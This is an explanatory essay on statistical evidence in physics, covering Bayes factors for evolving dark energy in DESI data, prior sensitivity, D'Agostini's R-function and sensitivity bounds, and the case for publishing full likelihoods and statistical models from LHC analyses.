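In other searches the null hypothesis is artificial. The Standard Model predicts that a few in a billion B_s mesons, a type of heavy particle, decay into two muons. When physicists tested for this decay, their null hypothesis was that it never happens, which almost none of them believed. They rejected that hypothesis at 5 sigma in 2013, but they wanted to know whether the measured rate agreed with the prediction. Because the prediction gives a specific alternative to zero, a Bayes factor comparing the two doesn't need a wide prior.

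### Evolving dark energy in the DESI survey

Cosmologists are now facing this disagreement over a possible major discovery. Dark energy is the name for whatever causes the expansion of the universe to accelerate. In the standard cosmological model its density never changes, and w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, is always −1. The usual alternative lets w change as the universe expands:

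w = w₀ + w_a (1 − a)

Here a is the size of the universe relative to today, w₀ is the present value of w, and w_a describes how w has changed. The standard model is the single point w₀ = −1, w_a = 0 in this wider family of models, so it is an exact null hypothesis.

DESI measures cosmic distances using a characteristic spacing that sound waves in the early universe left between galaxies. In 2025 the collaboration combined its second data release with observations of the cosmic microwave background (CMB) and supernovae, and reported a preference for evolving dark energy of up to 4.2 sigma. Ong, Yallup and Handley (2025), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Evidence for Evolving Dark Energy*, calculated Bayes factors for the same combinations, using DESI's uniform priors of −3 to 1 for w₀ and −3 to 2 for w_a.

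| Data | Preference for evolving dark energy | Log Bayes factor for evolving dark energy | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DESI alone | 1.7 sigma | −1.47 ± 0.11 | 4.3 to 1 for constant |
| DESI and CMB | 3.1 sigma | −0.57 ± 0.26 | 1.8 to 1 for constant |
| DESI, CMB and Pantheon+ supernovae | 2.8 sigma | −1.70 ± 0.26 | 5.5 to 1 for constant |
| DESI, CMB and Union3 supernovae | 3.8 sigma | +1.37 ± 0.27 | 3.9 to 1 for evolving |
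| DESI, CMB and DES-SN5YR supernovae | 4.2 sigma | +3.32 ± 0.27 | 28 to 1 for evolving |
| DESI, CMB and DES-Dovekie supernovae | 3.2 sigma | −0.30 ± 0.19 | 1.35 to 1 for constant |

DES-Dovekie is a recalibrated version of DES-SN5YR. Its 3.2 sigma figure comes from the team that recalibrated it. They used a broader set of CMB data than Ong and his colleagues did, so the two figures in that row are not strictly comparable.

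For DESI and the CMB, the best-fitting w₀ and w_a make the data about 520 times as probable as constant dark energy does. But the Bayes factor is only 0.57, because averaging over the prior reduces the ratio about 900-fold. Ong, Yallup and Handley (2026) attribute the conflict to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox in a longer companion paper, *The Bayesian view of DESI DR2 with unimpeded*. They also checked whether DESI's p-values might be wrong. A million simulated data sets gave 1.8 sigma for DESI alone, compared with 1.7 from the standard formula, so the formula slightly understated the significance. Repeating this check for the combinations with the CMB was impractical.

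The Bayes factor for DESI and the CMB only weakly favours constant dark energy. Someone who began at even odds would still give evolving dark energy a 36% chance. Replacing one analysis of the Planck satellite's CMB data with another changes the odds to 1.6 to 1 in favour of evolving dark energy. A modest change of prior could also reverse the odds. A parallel study by Hergt and colleagues used a range for w₀ half as wide, from −2 to 0. If the data already rule out the values it omits, this narrower range alone would double the Bayes factor for evolving dark energy and tip the odds very slightly in its favour. Ong and colleagues regard the sensitivity to the prior as a useful safeguard against false discoveries, but how well it protects against them depends on the ranges someone chooses.

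The choice of supernovae has a larger effect. The two statistics agree better here than their signs suggest, since they rank the four supernova samples in the same order and both fell when DES-Dovekie replaced DES-SN5YR. Ong and colleagues had traced the high odds to a 2.95 sigma disagreement between DESI and DES-SN5YR under the standard model, which evolving dark energy could account for. Recalibration reduced the disagreement to 1.96 sigma. Ong and colleagues also express the odds of 28 to 1 as 3.07 sigma, using the same doubtful conversion as exoplanet researchers.

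Newer analyses have brought the sigmas closer together. In *DESI DR2 Results IV*, Adame, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) still used the second data release but added information from hydrogen clouds in front of distant quasars. They found a preference for evolution of 2.7 sigma with the CMB, and 3.2 sigma with the CMB and supernovae. In *Supernovae Unite*, Camilleri, Lee and colleagues (2026) merged Pantheon+ and the DES sample into a consistent set of 2,884 likely supernovae. With the CMB and galaxy surveys, they found 3.3 sigma by one frequentist method and 3.1 by another, but only a weak Bayesian preference for evolution. A companion paper on the supernovae's host galaxies, also called *Supernovae Unite* (2026), reports that three revised samples now each give about 3 sigma.

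Neither statistic accounts for an error left out of the model. Efstathiou (2026), in *A precise test of the ΛCDM cosmology with baryon acoustic oscillations*, tests for evolving dark energy without CMB data and finds a preference for it of only 1.6 sigma with the merged supernova sample. The preference is 2.0 sigma with DES-Dovekie, but 0.25 sigma after removing that sample's nearest supernovae, which came from other surveys. To establish a departure from the standard model, astronomers would need to calibrate the brightness of near and distant supernovae against each other to about 1%.

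The CMB data could also be misleading. Free electrons scattered some of the CMB's light on its way to Earth, and the amount of scattering is hard to measure. If there was more scattering than Planck's data indicate, the CMB would imply less matter and agree better with DESI, and the conflict over negative neutrino masses would ease. But that much scattering is hard to reconcile with Planck's measurements, and Efstathiou presents it only as a possibility to rule out. He concludes that there is not yet a compelling case for evolving dark energy. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026), however, quotes Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, as "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected.

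### Reducing the dependence on the prior

Taking the prior from theory is the best remedy where theory is specific enough. If a theory predicts one value, as for the B_s decay, the penalty disappears. If it predicts a range, the penalty reflects the width of that range. But the searches with the largest penalties often have little theory to guide them. Many speculative models predict a heavier relative of the Z boson, a carrier of the weak force, without giving a reliable value for its mass or production rate. Theorists can also adjust a model after seeing the data, which would make the prior too favourable.

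When theory gives no basis for choosing t, some statisticians set it by a rule. Jeffreys suggested using the error of a single observation, because nothing else in the problem sets a scale. That works for repeated readings of one instrument, but Cousins objects that in particle physics the final error combines collisions, calibration runs and simulations, so it is unclear what a single observation would be. Bartlett and David Cox suggested shrinking t as the measurement becomes more precise, because people usually test a null hypothesis only when the serious alternatives lie close to it. This would stop the penalty from growing, but it does not describe the kaon search, where physicists considered effects thousands of times larger than the error.

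Authors can instead show the Bayes factor for a range of priors, so that readers can choose the one nearest their own view. For a 3 sigma result, the Bayes factor favours an effect by at most 18 to 1, which is not strong evidence. It reaches that maximum when the prior width t is 2.8 times the error, and falls to even when t is 90 times the error. A 5 sigma result favours an effect for every width up to about 270,000 times the error, so few disputes about the prior could reverse that conclusion.

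Thorngren and colleagues recommend testing how sensitive a Bayes factor is to the priors. When they widened the priors' standard deviations from 2 to 1,000 in their sloping-line example, the Bayes factor for a slope fell from 2,465 to 9.9, although the fitted parameters hardly changed. They warn that researchers sometimes narrow their priors to speed up a calculation, without realising that this raises the Bayes factor. They also suggest reporting the Akaike information criterion, which scores each model by its best fit, minus a fixed penalty for each extra parameter. The criterion doesn't use a prior, but its penalty is so small that an effect of only 1.5 sigma is enough to justify one extra parameter. It therefore cannot replace a demanding test for a discovery.

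A single upper bound on the Bayes factor is shorter to report than a range. For bell-curve priors centred on zero, the largest possible Bayes factor in favour of an effect is exp[(z² − 1)/2] / z, which is 18 to 1 at 3 sigma and 33,000 to 1 at 5 sigma. The bound for DESI and the CMB, with two free parameters, is about 30 to 1, the same as the general bound for a p-value of that size. Someone who gave evolving dark energy one chance in 100 beforehand should therefore be at most about 24% sure of it after seeing those data, whichever of these priors they use.

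A low bound shows that the evidence for an effect is weak, but a high bound can overstate the evidence, because a realistic prior may give much lower odds. The bound also cannot be used to show evidence against an effect. It never falls below even odds, because a prior concentrated close enough to zero makes the alternative almost identical to the null hypothesis. After a search that finds nothing, the bound would be 1 to 1, even if the experiment had excluded every large signal.

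## Sensitivity bounds and the R-function

When the strength of a signal is unknown, a Bayes factor averages the likelihood over a prior for that strength. D'Agostini and Pia Astone proposed that experimenters skip this averaging and publish the likelihood ratio for every possible strength as a curve, called the R-function. A team that finds nothing could summarize its search with one point on the curve, the sensitivity bound. They meant the proposal for searches whose data limit a quantity on only one side.

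### Open and closed likelihoods

D'Agostini sorts measurements by the shape of their likelihood. A closed likelihood falls to practically zero on both sides of its peak, as in most measurements of a known particle's mass. An open likelihood falls to practically zero on only one side. A run with no observed events has an open likelihood, e^(−s), where s is the expected number of signal events. Such a run would almost never occur if s = 20, but it is 90% as probable if s = 0.1 as if s = 0, and 99.9% as probable if s = 0.001, so we cannot use it to distinguish between such small values.

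With a closed likelihood, the choice of prior usually makes a modest difference. Suppose a detector records five events over an expected background of only 0.1. That count is over two million times as probable under the best-fitting signal as under no signal, so the likelihood is closed for practical purposes. A flat prior gives a 95% credible upper limit of 10.4 signal events, and a logarithmic prior, which assigns equal probability to each power of ten, gives 9.0. D'Agostini and Giuseppe Degrassi found similar stability when they estimated the Higgs mass from precise measurements of other particles. In one version, replacing a prior flat in the logarithm of the mass with one flat in the mass moved the estimate from 120 ± 60 GeV to 150 ± 70 GeV.

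After a run with no events, the same two priors give results that differ much more. A flat prior makes the range from 1 to 10 events nine times as probable as the range from 0 to 1. After the empty run, it gives the usual 95% upper limit of 3.0 events, but it also implies 99% credence that the signal is above 0.01 events. Astone and D'Agostini remark that researchers readily publish the upper limit but would feel uncomfortable stating the lower bound.

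A logarithmic prior has a density proportional to 1/s. It cannot extend down to zero, because infinitely many powers of ten lie below 1 and together they would take all the probability. The analyst therefore has to choose a smallest strength, s_min. The 95% upper limit U is then the solution of

∫ from U to ∞ of (e^(−s)/s) ds = 0.05 × ∫ from s_min to ∞ of (e^(−s)/s) ds

| Prior | 95% upper limit on s after an empty run | Credence that s is below 3.0 |
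|---|---|---|
| Flat in s | 3.00 | 95% |
| Flat in a coupling constant, if s is proportional to its square | 1.92 | 98.6% |
| Logarithmic, starting at 0.1 | 1.56 | 99.3% |
| Logarithmic, starting at 0.01 | 1.05 | 99.7% |
| Logarithmic, starting at 0.001 | 0.79 | 99.8% |
| Logarithmic, starting at 0.000001 | 0.43 | 99.9% |

Lowering the prior's starting point adds prior probability to a region where the likelihood is flat. The data do not reduce this probability, so the limit falls even though the experiment has provided no new information.

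Researchers still run into this problem. *Dual-Backend Multibeam Position Switching Targeted SETI Observations toward Nearby Active Planet-Hosting Systems* (2025) reports a search for radio signals from extraterrestrial technology. It uses a prior proportional to 1/f for an unknown fraction f, so it has to start its integral at a small positive number to obtain a 95% limit. The effect is sometimes tolerable. In *Probing a 146 GeV cLFV scalar using the LHC and low-energy experiments* (2026), a study of a hypothetical particle, moving the lower end of the prior by a factor of ten changed the 95% limits on the particle's couplings by less than 30%. One step in the table changes the limit by about as much, but two analysts may choose starting points many steps apart.

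Changing the prior can move the lower end of a credible interval much further than the upper end. *LIGO-Virgo-KAGRA stochastic constraints on first-order phase transitions* (2026) considers gravitational waves that an abrupt change in the early universe might have produced. Switching from a flat to a logarithmic prior lowered the top of the 68% interval for one energy scale by a factor of 2.6 and the bottom by a factor of about 50, from 16 million GeV to 300,000 GeV. The paper infers that the data limit this scale mainly from above and that the prior largely determines the lower end.

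### Deriving and reading the R-function

The R-function separates what an open likelihood contributes from what the prior contributes. It is the likelihood at each signal strength divided by the likelihood at a strength too small for the experiment to detect, which in a counting experiment is zero:

R(s) = P(n | s, b) / P(n | 0, b) = e^(−s) (1 + s/b)ⁿ

This is the earlier formula for the Bayes factor of an exact signal against background alone, now read as a curve over all values of s. By Bayes' theorem, it is also a ratio of changes in credence:

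R(s) = [posterior(s) / prior(s)] / [posterior(0) / prior(0)]

D'Agostini therefore calls R the "relative belief updating ratio". (Evans and Zheng's relative belief ratio is posterior(s)/prior(s) alone, and they do not allow rescaling it by a constant.) Readers can multiply their own prior curve by R and rescale the product to an area of 1 to get their posterior.

The next table gives R for b = 1 and three possible counts.

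| Signal s | R if n = 0 | R if n = 1 | R if n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 12 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.092 | 57 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.0005 | 7.3 |
| 20 | 0.000000002 | 0.00000004 | 0.008 |

Where R is close to 1, the experiment has no sensitivity. Someone who was already sure that the signal was below 0.01 events learns almost nothing from any of these runs. Where R is close to 0, the data rule the value out for everyone except readers with an extremely strong prior in its favour. Values with R above 1 gain support relative to no signal, which happens only if the count exceeds the expected background. R then peaks at s = n − b. With five events, it peaks at 57 when s = 4 and stays above 1 up to s = 13.3.

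A person can reasonably doubt a signal even when R has a high peak. Astone and D'Agostini imagine a search for bursts of gravitational waves that lasts 1,000 days and records 38 coincidences, when 20 are expected by chance. R peaks at about 600, for a signal of 18 bursts. They consider three physicists who each have a rough idea of how often bursts occur, if they occur at all. Each physicist's prior is a bell curve in the base-10 logarithm of the rate, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

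| Physicist | Centre of the prior | Credence in at least one burst per 100 days, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | One burst per 10,000 days | 0.003% | 0.9% |
| Hesitant | One burst per 1,000 days | 2.3% | 50% |
| Optimistic | One burst per 100 days | 50% | 85% |

All three can accept the same published curve. If independent evidence of the same strength kept arriving, the sceptic would reach the hesitant physicist's position after about the second result and be strongly convinced after the fourth.

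### Combining experiments

R-functions from independent experiments multiply, as Bayes factors do. Suppose a run with b = 1 records five events and an identical second run records none. The product of their R-functions is e^(−2s)(1 + s)⁵, which peaks at only 4.9, at s = 1.5, and falls to 0.05 at s = 6.6, compared with s = 17.6 for the first run alone. Including very noisy data does no harm, because their R is close to 1 wherever better data are informative. For example, a run with 1,000 events over an expected background of 1,000 has an R of 0.996 at s = 3.

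Pooling the counts from two periods before computing R can waste information if one period is noisier than the other. In a simulation by Astone and D'Agostini, a quiet period yields nine coincidences where chance would produce 2.7, and an equally long noisy period yields 26 where chance would produce 20. R for the quiet period alone peaks at about 93. Multiplying the two periods' R curves raises the peak to about 210, but pooling the counts lowers it to 18, because pooling discards which coincidences came from the quiet period.

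Multiplying the curves works only if both describe the same burst rate. A noisy detector may register only strong bursts while a quiet one also registers weaker ones, in which case they measure different rates. In the simulation, Astone and D'Agostini first discarded the quiet period's weaker events so that both periods had the same threshold.

### The sensitivity bound

A team that considers its search unsuccessful may want to quote a single number. D'Agostini suggests the value at which R falls to 0.05, and calls it the standard sensitivity bound. With b = 1, the bound is 3.0 for no observed events, 4.7 for one and 17.6 for five. Astone and D'Agostini prefer 0.05 to other levels because it reproduces the customary limit of three events when none are observed. For a quantity such as the Higgs mass, the experiment loses sensitivity at large values instead of small ones, so the bound is a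 lower bound.

The bound has no probability attached, because R contains no prior for the signal. As the first table shows, after an empty run a reader's credence that the signal is below 3.0 could be 95% or 99.9%. In the first of Cousins's three kaon searches, where theory required a larger signal, it would be 10% or less. D'Agostini compares the bound to a hedge between the region where an experiment can detect a signal and the region where it cannot. He would drop the abbreviation "C.L." (confidence level) because he expects readers to take any percentage attached to a limit as a degree of belief.

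He also advises against quoting the bound precisely. With b = 1 and no signal, there is a 37% chance of seeing no events (a bound of 3.0), a 37% chance of seeing one (4.7) and an 18% chance of seeing two (7.2). Chance alone can therefore more than double the bound, though none of these counts should change anyone's opinion much. Astone and D'Agostini recommend stating only the bound's order of magnitude. D'Agostini treats limits like uncertainties, which nobody needs to know to several digits.

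Researchers who want to state a probability can give a "probabilistic bound", which is a credible limit with a stated prior. Astone and D'Agostini compare sensitivity and probabilistic bounds for the 1,000-day search, where 20 accidental coincidences were expected.

| Coincidences recorded | 95% probabilistic bound with a flat prior | Sensitivity bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| 15 | 7.3 | 8.1 |
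| 20 | 10.6 | 13.0 |
| 29 | 19.6 | 29.0 |
| 38 | 29.8 | 51.3 |

They consider the two columns very similar because a bound needs little precision. This is reasonable for the low counts, but with 38 coincidences the sensitivity bound is 72% higher. An excess raises R far above 1, so R falls to 0.05 only at a much larger signal.

The sensitivity bound is easy to confuse with the expected limit, which physicists often call an experiment's "sensitivity", and with Lokhov and Tkachov's "sensitivity limit", which is a confidence limit. For an empty run with b = 2.5, both of those limits are 3.8, while the sensitivity bound is 3.0.

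### Uses in particle physics and gravitational-wave searches

D'Agostini and Degrassi applied the method to LEP's search for the Higgs boson. Their R-function is close to 0 for light Higgs bosons, which LEP would have produced in large numbers, and rises to 1 for masses beyond the collider's reach. They could not build the curve from the published limits and needed more detailed information. For L3, one of the four experiments, they assumed a curve equal to the average of the other three.

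The ZEUS experiment, at the HERA collider in Hamburg, looked for a new kind of interaction between electrons and quarks, which would be weaker the higher its energy scale. D'Agostini used ZEUS's published log-likelihood formulas to plot R-functions for the interaction's two possible signs, positive and negative. He doubted that any physicist who saw the two curves would find a substantial difference between the energy scales they excluded.

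With two unknown quantities, the R-function becomes a surface. Astone and D'Agostini point to a 1999 comparison of the neutrino experiments LSND and KARMEN, which plotted log-likelihoods this way. LSND had presented its result as a few favoured spots on a map of two neutrino properties, which gave the impression that its data excluded everything else. The surface showed that LSND excluded only a region that KARMEN also excluded, and that it had no sensitivity over most of the rest of the map.

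*Analysis of 3 years of data from the gravitational wave detectors* (Astone, Bassan and colleagues, 2012) uses the R-function to analyse data from two detectors, Explorer and Nautilus. Each was a three-metre aluminium cylinder, cooled to about 2 degrees above absolute zero, that would vibrate when a gravitational wave passed. The team divided 761 days of usable data into five periods and multiplied the R-functions for those periods together. This let them keep a noisy 12-day stretch from late 2007, which a conventional analysis would have discarded, without treating it specially or harming the result.

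The team took the burst rate at which R = 0.05 as its upper limit, but called it a "95% confidence limit", the label that D'Agostini wanted to abolish. It also described the result as a Bayesian limit with a flat prior. It could not use earlier limits as a prior because other teams had defined theirs differently. The Bayesian description is exactly right for the strongest bursts, where the detectors recorded no coincidences. For the weakest bursts, they recorded 1,647 coincidences where about 1,687 accidental ones were expected, and the R = 0.05 point is about 14% above the flat-prior limit. The difference hardly matters for the physics, but it shows that, even with a flat prior, the burst rate does not always have a 95% probability of being below the R = 0.05 point.

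### Uses in cosmology since 2019

Few people were using the method by the time Gariazzo (2019) revived it in *Constraining power of open likelihoods, made prior-independent* to bound the total mass of the three types of neutrino. Cosmological data had given only an upper limit on this mass, and analysts disagreed about whether the prior should begin at zero or at the minimum of about 0.06 eV required by other experiments. Gariazzo set the cut-off at ln R = −5 (R = 0.0067). This gave an upper bound of 0.4 eV from the Planck satellite's observations of the cosmic microwave background, and 0.2 eV after adding galaxy surveys. The curves of R were flat below about 0.01 eV.

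These figures are now out of date. *The Cosmological Parameters (2025)* (2026) gives limits of 0.17 eV from the microwave background alone and 0.071 eV with data from DESI. Part of the difference comes from the choice of cut-off, since the Planck collaboration's own 95% limits, from much the same data as Gariazzo's, were about 0.25 eV and 0.12 eV.

Gariazzo also extended the method to cover several cosmological models by averaging over them, weighting each by its prior and how well it explains the data. Di Valentino, Gariazzo and colleagues applied this to data from two ground-based telescopes, ACT and SPT, in *Impact of the damping tail on neutrino mass constraints* (2023). They plotted R and marked the levels e^(−1) and e^(−3), but their headline results were still 95% limits, of 0.24 eV with ACT and 0.30 eV with SPT. In *Neutrino masses in cosmology* (2024), Gariazzo recommended presenting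 neutrino-mass limits with the R-function, because there is no good argument for choosing any particular lower end for a logarithmic prior.

*The NANOGrav 15-year Data Set* (2023) uses the same construction under another name. NANOGrav times the radio pulses of rapidly spinning dead stars, and found signs of a background of very slow gravitational waves. Pairs of giant black holes are the natural explanation, but the paper also tests exotic ones. For each exotic parameter θ it defines a "K ratio", the likelihood at θ divided by the likelihood on the plateau where the exotic signal becomes negligible. It sets the bound where K falls to 1/10, which on Jeffreys's scale makes the exotic signal "strongly disfavored". The paper also gives a convenient way to calculate K:

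K(θ) = B × posterior(θ) / prior(θ)

Here B is the Bayes factor for the model with the exotic signal against the same model without it. The formula works because posterior(θ)/prior(θ) equals 1/B on the plateau, so multiplying by B sets the plateau to 1.

### Weaknesses of the bound

No principle determines how small R must be to count as low. Astone and D'Agostini chose 0.05, NANOGrav chose 0.1, and Gariazzo chose 0.0067. D'Agostini mentions 0.5 and 0.01 as alternatives. With b = 1, these levels give the following bounds.

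| Level of R | No events | One event | Five events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 14.3 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 16.7 |
| 0.05 | 3.0 | 4.7 | 17.6 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 6.6 | 19.8 |
| 0.0067 | 5.0 | 7.1 | 20.3 |

Confidence levels of 90% and 95% are conventions too. Readers who have the curve can apply any level, but readers who have only the bounds from two experiments cannot compare them unless both used the same level.

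The method also removes only the prior for θ. NANOGrav describes K as "immune to prior effects", but the calculation first averages over all the other unknown parameters, using their priors. Suppose the background in the counting experiment could be either 0.5 or 1.5, and the detector records five events. If the two backgrounds are equally probable, R at s = 4 is 24. If the lower one has a prior probability of 90%, R is 110. The sensitivity bound changes much less, from 16.5 to 19.0. If the detector records no events, the background still cancels out of R, however uncertain it is.

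Physicists can avoid these priors by using a profile likelihood, which takes the best-fitting values of the other parameters at each value of the one they care about. In the example, this gives a ratio of 12. *Living at the Edge* (2024) uses profile likelihoods to check the cosmological bound on neutrino masses. Gariazzo replies that a profile depends on a single best-fitting point, while R accounts for the whole range of possibilities and can give more cautious limits when the likelihood has several peaks. R also takes less computation in cosmology, where repeatedly finding the exact best fit is slow and numerically unreliable.

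A downward fluctuation can still make the bound misleadingly strict. If a quantity cannot be negative and its measurement has bell-curve errors with a standard deviation of 1, the sensitivity bound is 2.4 for a reading of 0, but 1.2 for a reading of −2. The lower reading is stronger evidence against large values if the error model is right, but the R-function does not correct for an unrecognised fault that lowered the reading.

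When a problem has no other unknown parameters, the sensitivity bound is a likelihood-ratio limit at 20 to 1. Di Valentino and colleagues acknowledge this equivalence in simple cases, and Astone and D'Agostini say that R contains the same information as the likelihood. The main addition in Astone and D'Agostini's R is to fix the reference point where the experiment has no sensitivity. An alternative is to compare each value with the best-fitting one. For five events with b = 1, the likelihood falls to 5% of its maximum at s = 11.6, where R is still 2.9. Astone and D'Agostini object that this rule would place the bound at a signal that fits the data better than no signal does.

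Their preferred bound also has a drawback, because it hides an excess. A bound of 17.6 looks like the result of an insensitive search, but it comes from five observed events with an expected background of 1, which favour a signal of four events over no signal by 57 to 1. D'Agostini answers that the bound is only for searches the team considers unsuccessful, and that the R-function is the real result. But somebody then has to decide which searches were unsuccessful, and one of his aims was to report results in a way that does not depend on what the team believes it has found.

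The bound alone is also not enough to combine experiments. An empty run in a detector about six times less efficient would give the same bound of 17.6. Adding an empty second run at normal efficiency, with b = 1, would lower the bound to 6.6 if the first run had five events, and to 2.6 if it was empty.

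## Publishing the whole likelihood function

The R-function is a rescaled likelihood, so a team can also publish the likelihood itself for every value of the parameter. Readers can then apply their own priors, compute their own limits and combine experiments. In *Minimum Bias Legacy of Search Results*, D'Agostini (2002) urged teams to do this after LEP closed, arguing that a result belongs to the community that made the research possible.

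### Two experiments with the same limit

Suppose two teams look for the same signal with equally efficient detectors. The first expects 0.1 background events and records one. The second expects 3.1 and records three. Neyman's construction gives both teams a 95% upper limit of about 4.65 signal events, so a reader who sees only the limits can't tell the results apart. The likelihoods, divided here by their values at s = 0, are quite different.

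| Signal s | First team | Second team | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 0.95 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 0.85 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 0.60 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| 4.65 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

Someone who starts with even odds between no signal and a signal of one event should be 80% sure of the signal given only the first team's result, but 46% sure given only the second team's. Background alone would produce an event in only about a tenth of runs like the first team's, while the second team saw as many events as it expected from background.

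A reader who has only the two limits cannot combine them and could at best quote 4.65 again, although the two runs together contain twice as much data. Multiplying the likelihoods and applying a uniform prior gives a combined limit of 3.2. The published limits would be the same if both teams had obtained the first result, or if both had obtained the second. But the product of the likelihoods would favour a signal of one event over no signal by 16 to 1 in the first case, and no signal over a signal of one event by 1.4 to 1 in the second.

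D'Agostini ran into this problem around 1990, when he reviewed searches for structure inside the electron. Because physicists could not combine the limits, they tended to quote only the strictest one, which often came from the largest fluctuation rather than the best experiment. In the worst case he found, a team's data implied an upper limit of 1.3 TeV on an energy scale, but the team had published that number as a lower limit.

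### The case for likelihoods in other sciences

In *Likelihood functions, p-values, and the replication crisis*, Yudkowsky proposes that all experimental scientists report likelihoods and raw data instead of p-values. The replication crisis is the discovery that many published findings, especially in psychology, do not reappear when other researchers repeat the experiment. Yudkowsky presents the proposal as a dialogue between a Bayesian and a sceptical scientist, and warns that the scientist's lines may not represent frequentism fairly.

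Reporting likelihoods can show that a "failed" replication is evidence for the null hypothesis. Suppose an early study suggests that a coin lands heads five times in six, and a second team tosses it ten times and gets six heads. By the usual standard, the second team has only failed to reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair. But its result is 3.8 times as probable if the coin is fair as if it lands heads five times in six, so it is modest evidence for a fair coin. Yudkowsky hopes journals would be more willing to publish such results if nobody labelled them negative.

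Likelihoods can also show that two apparent successes contradict each other. In Yudkowsky's example, one experiment finds an effect of 0.4 and another finds 0.1, both statistically significant. If the standard errors are 0.1 and 0.03, each result is more than 3 sigma from zero, but no single effect size fits both well. The combined likelihood at the best single effect size is only 1.6% of its value when each experiment has its own effect size. A reader could also find this conflict from the estimates and their errors, which physicists routinely publish, so publishing likelihoods helps most in fields where papers emphasise p-values.

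### Problems that likelihoods leave unsolved

Many hypotheses are too vague to have a likelihood. "People prefer green biscuits to red ones" gives no probability for any particular result until somebody specifies how strong the preference is. Plotting the likelihood for every possible strength solves this problem, but the curve still depends on other assumptions, such as that people choose independently of one another. Yudkowsky suggests publishing the raw data as well, so that others can calculate likelihoods for hypotheses the researchers never considered.

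A likelihood curve also has a highest point even if every hypothesis on it is false. Yudkowsky suggests checking whether the best hypothesis fits the data much worse than it should if it were true. This is sensible, but it is in effect a goodness-of-fit test, so a scientist who gave up p-values completely would still need something very similar to them.

Selective publication is also still a problem. Suppose 100 laboratories test for an effect that does not exist, and journals publish only results above 1.64 sigma. About five laboratories will get such a result by chance. Each favours an effect of one standard error over no effect by at least 3.1 to 1, so a reader who multiplies the five together gets odds of over 300 to 1 for an effect that does not exist. Including the 95 unpublished results would easily reverse this conclusion.

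Yudkowsky accepts that better statistics alone will not stop journals favouring exciting results, and he did not expect scientists in general to adopt the proposal within ten years. The sceptical scientist in the dialogue adds that people know the faults of p-values from long experience, whereas a new system will have undiscovered faults. Particle physicists have begun to gain some experience of publishing full likelihood functions.

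### The agreement of January 2000

According to CERN Courier, 136 people attended a workshop on confidence limits at CERN on 17 and 18 January 2000. Cousins drew up a list of twelve points he thought physicists of different views could agree on. One was that experiments should publish enough information for readers to reconstruct at least an approximate likelihood, which both Bayesians and frequentists could use.

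D'Agostini recalls that the workshop agreed unanimously on publishing likelihoods, and he was surprised that this was still not standard practice two years later. Colleagues gave him two reasons why it never would be. Publishing a likelihood commits a team to much more than publishing a limit close to everyone else's, and the specialists who combine results might lose their privileged position if any student could combine them. He hoped that the real cause was inertia.

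### Uncertain backgrounds and other nuisance parameters

Nuisance parameters are also a technical obstacle. These are quantities, such as the background and the detector's efficiency, that affect the result but are not what the experiment is meant to measure. Physicists have to estimate them, although most of the examples so far assume that they know the background exactly. To get a curve for the signal alone, they can either profile, which means using the best-fitting nuisance parameters at each signal strength, or marginalise, which means averaging over a prior for them.

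The two methods can give different answers. Suppose a detector records three events and the expected background b is unknown. To estimate it, the physicists make a control run with the same expected background and no possible signal, and record nothing. Apart from a constant factor, the likelihood is

L(s, b) = (s + b)³ e^(−(s + b)) × e^(−b)

The last factor comes from the empty control run. The next table compares no signal with a signal of three events, using a uniform prior on b for the marginalised likelihood.

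| Signal s | Best-fitting b | Profile likelihood | Marginalised likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.168 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.344 | 1.139 |
| Ratio of s = 3 to s = 0 | | 8.0 | 3.0 |

The likelihood ratio favours the signal by 8 to 1 with profiling but by only 3 to 1 with marginalising. If there is no signal, a wide range of backgrounds explains the data almost as well as the best one does, whereas a signal of three events requires a background close to zero. Marginalising averages over the possible backgrounds, so this wider range counts in favour of no signal, while profiling uses only the best-fitting background for each hypothesis. But if other evidence shows that the background b is at most 1, a uniform prior from 0 to 1 raises the marginalised ratio to 15 to 1.

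The methods agree more closely as counts grow and the likelihood approaches a bell shape. With few events, even an exact frequentist treatment can give strange results. Cousins and Virgil Highland considered a search with no observed events and a 10% uncertainty in its luminosity, which determines how many collisions took place. The exact upper limit is slightly stricter than it would be if the luminosity were known perfectly. They found this so unacceptable that they averaged over the luminosity instead, although Neyman's theory does not justify this.

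A team that publishes only a profiled or marginalised curve has made this choice for its readers. Results that share a nuisance parameter also become harder to combine. Suppose a second run in the example also records three events, and both runs use the same empty control run. Multiplying their profile likelihood ratios gives 8 × 8, or 64 to 1 for the signal, but this counts the control run twice and fits the background separately for each run. Profiling the two runs together gives only 11 to 1.

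*Publishing statistical models* (Cranmer, Kraml and colleagues, 2021) therefore recommends publishing the full statistical model along with the observed data. The model gives the probability of any possible data for any values of the signal and nuisance parameters. With it, readers can profile or marginalise for themselves and avoid counting shared measurements twice. They can also simulate results the experiment might have obtained, which is often necessary for calculating p-values and coverage. The likelihood alone doesn't allow this, because it covers only the data the experiment recorded.

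### How many LHC analyses publish a model

ATLAS released its first full models in 2019, nearly two decades after the CERN workshop, in a plain-text format that does not depend on the experiment's software. Theorists can therefore replace the original signal in the file with the one their own theory predicts. By mid-2021 ATLAS had released eight models. Butterworth, Kraml and colleagues (2025), in *Reinterpretation and preservation of data and analyses in HEP*, found 41 by searching ATLAS's website and HEPData, the main public archive for results in particle physics. Of these, 21 came from studies of the top quark and 16 from searches for supersymmetry.

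That is still a small share. Butterworth and colleagues' figures imply that HEPData held about 2,200 entries from the LHC experiments, or more than 50 for every published model, and many LHC papers had no entry. But physicists do use the published models. Public programs for testing new theories against LHC data had incorporated 14 of the 16 supersymmetry searches, and theorists have used the top-quark models to look for general departures from the Standard Model.

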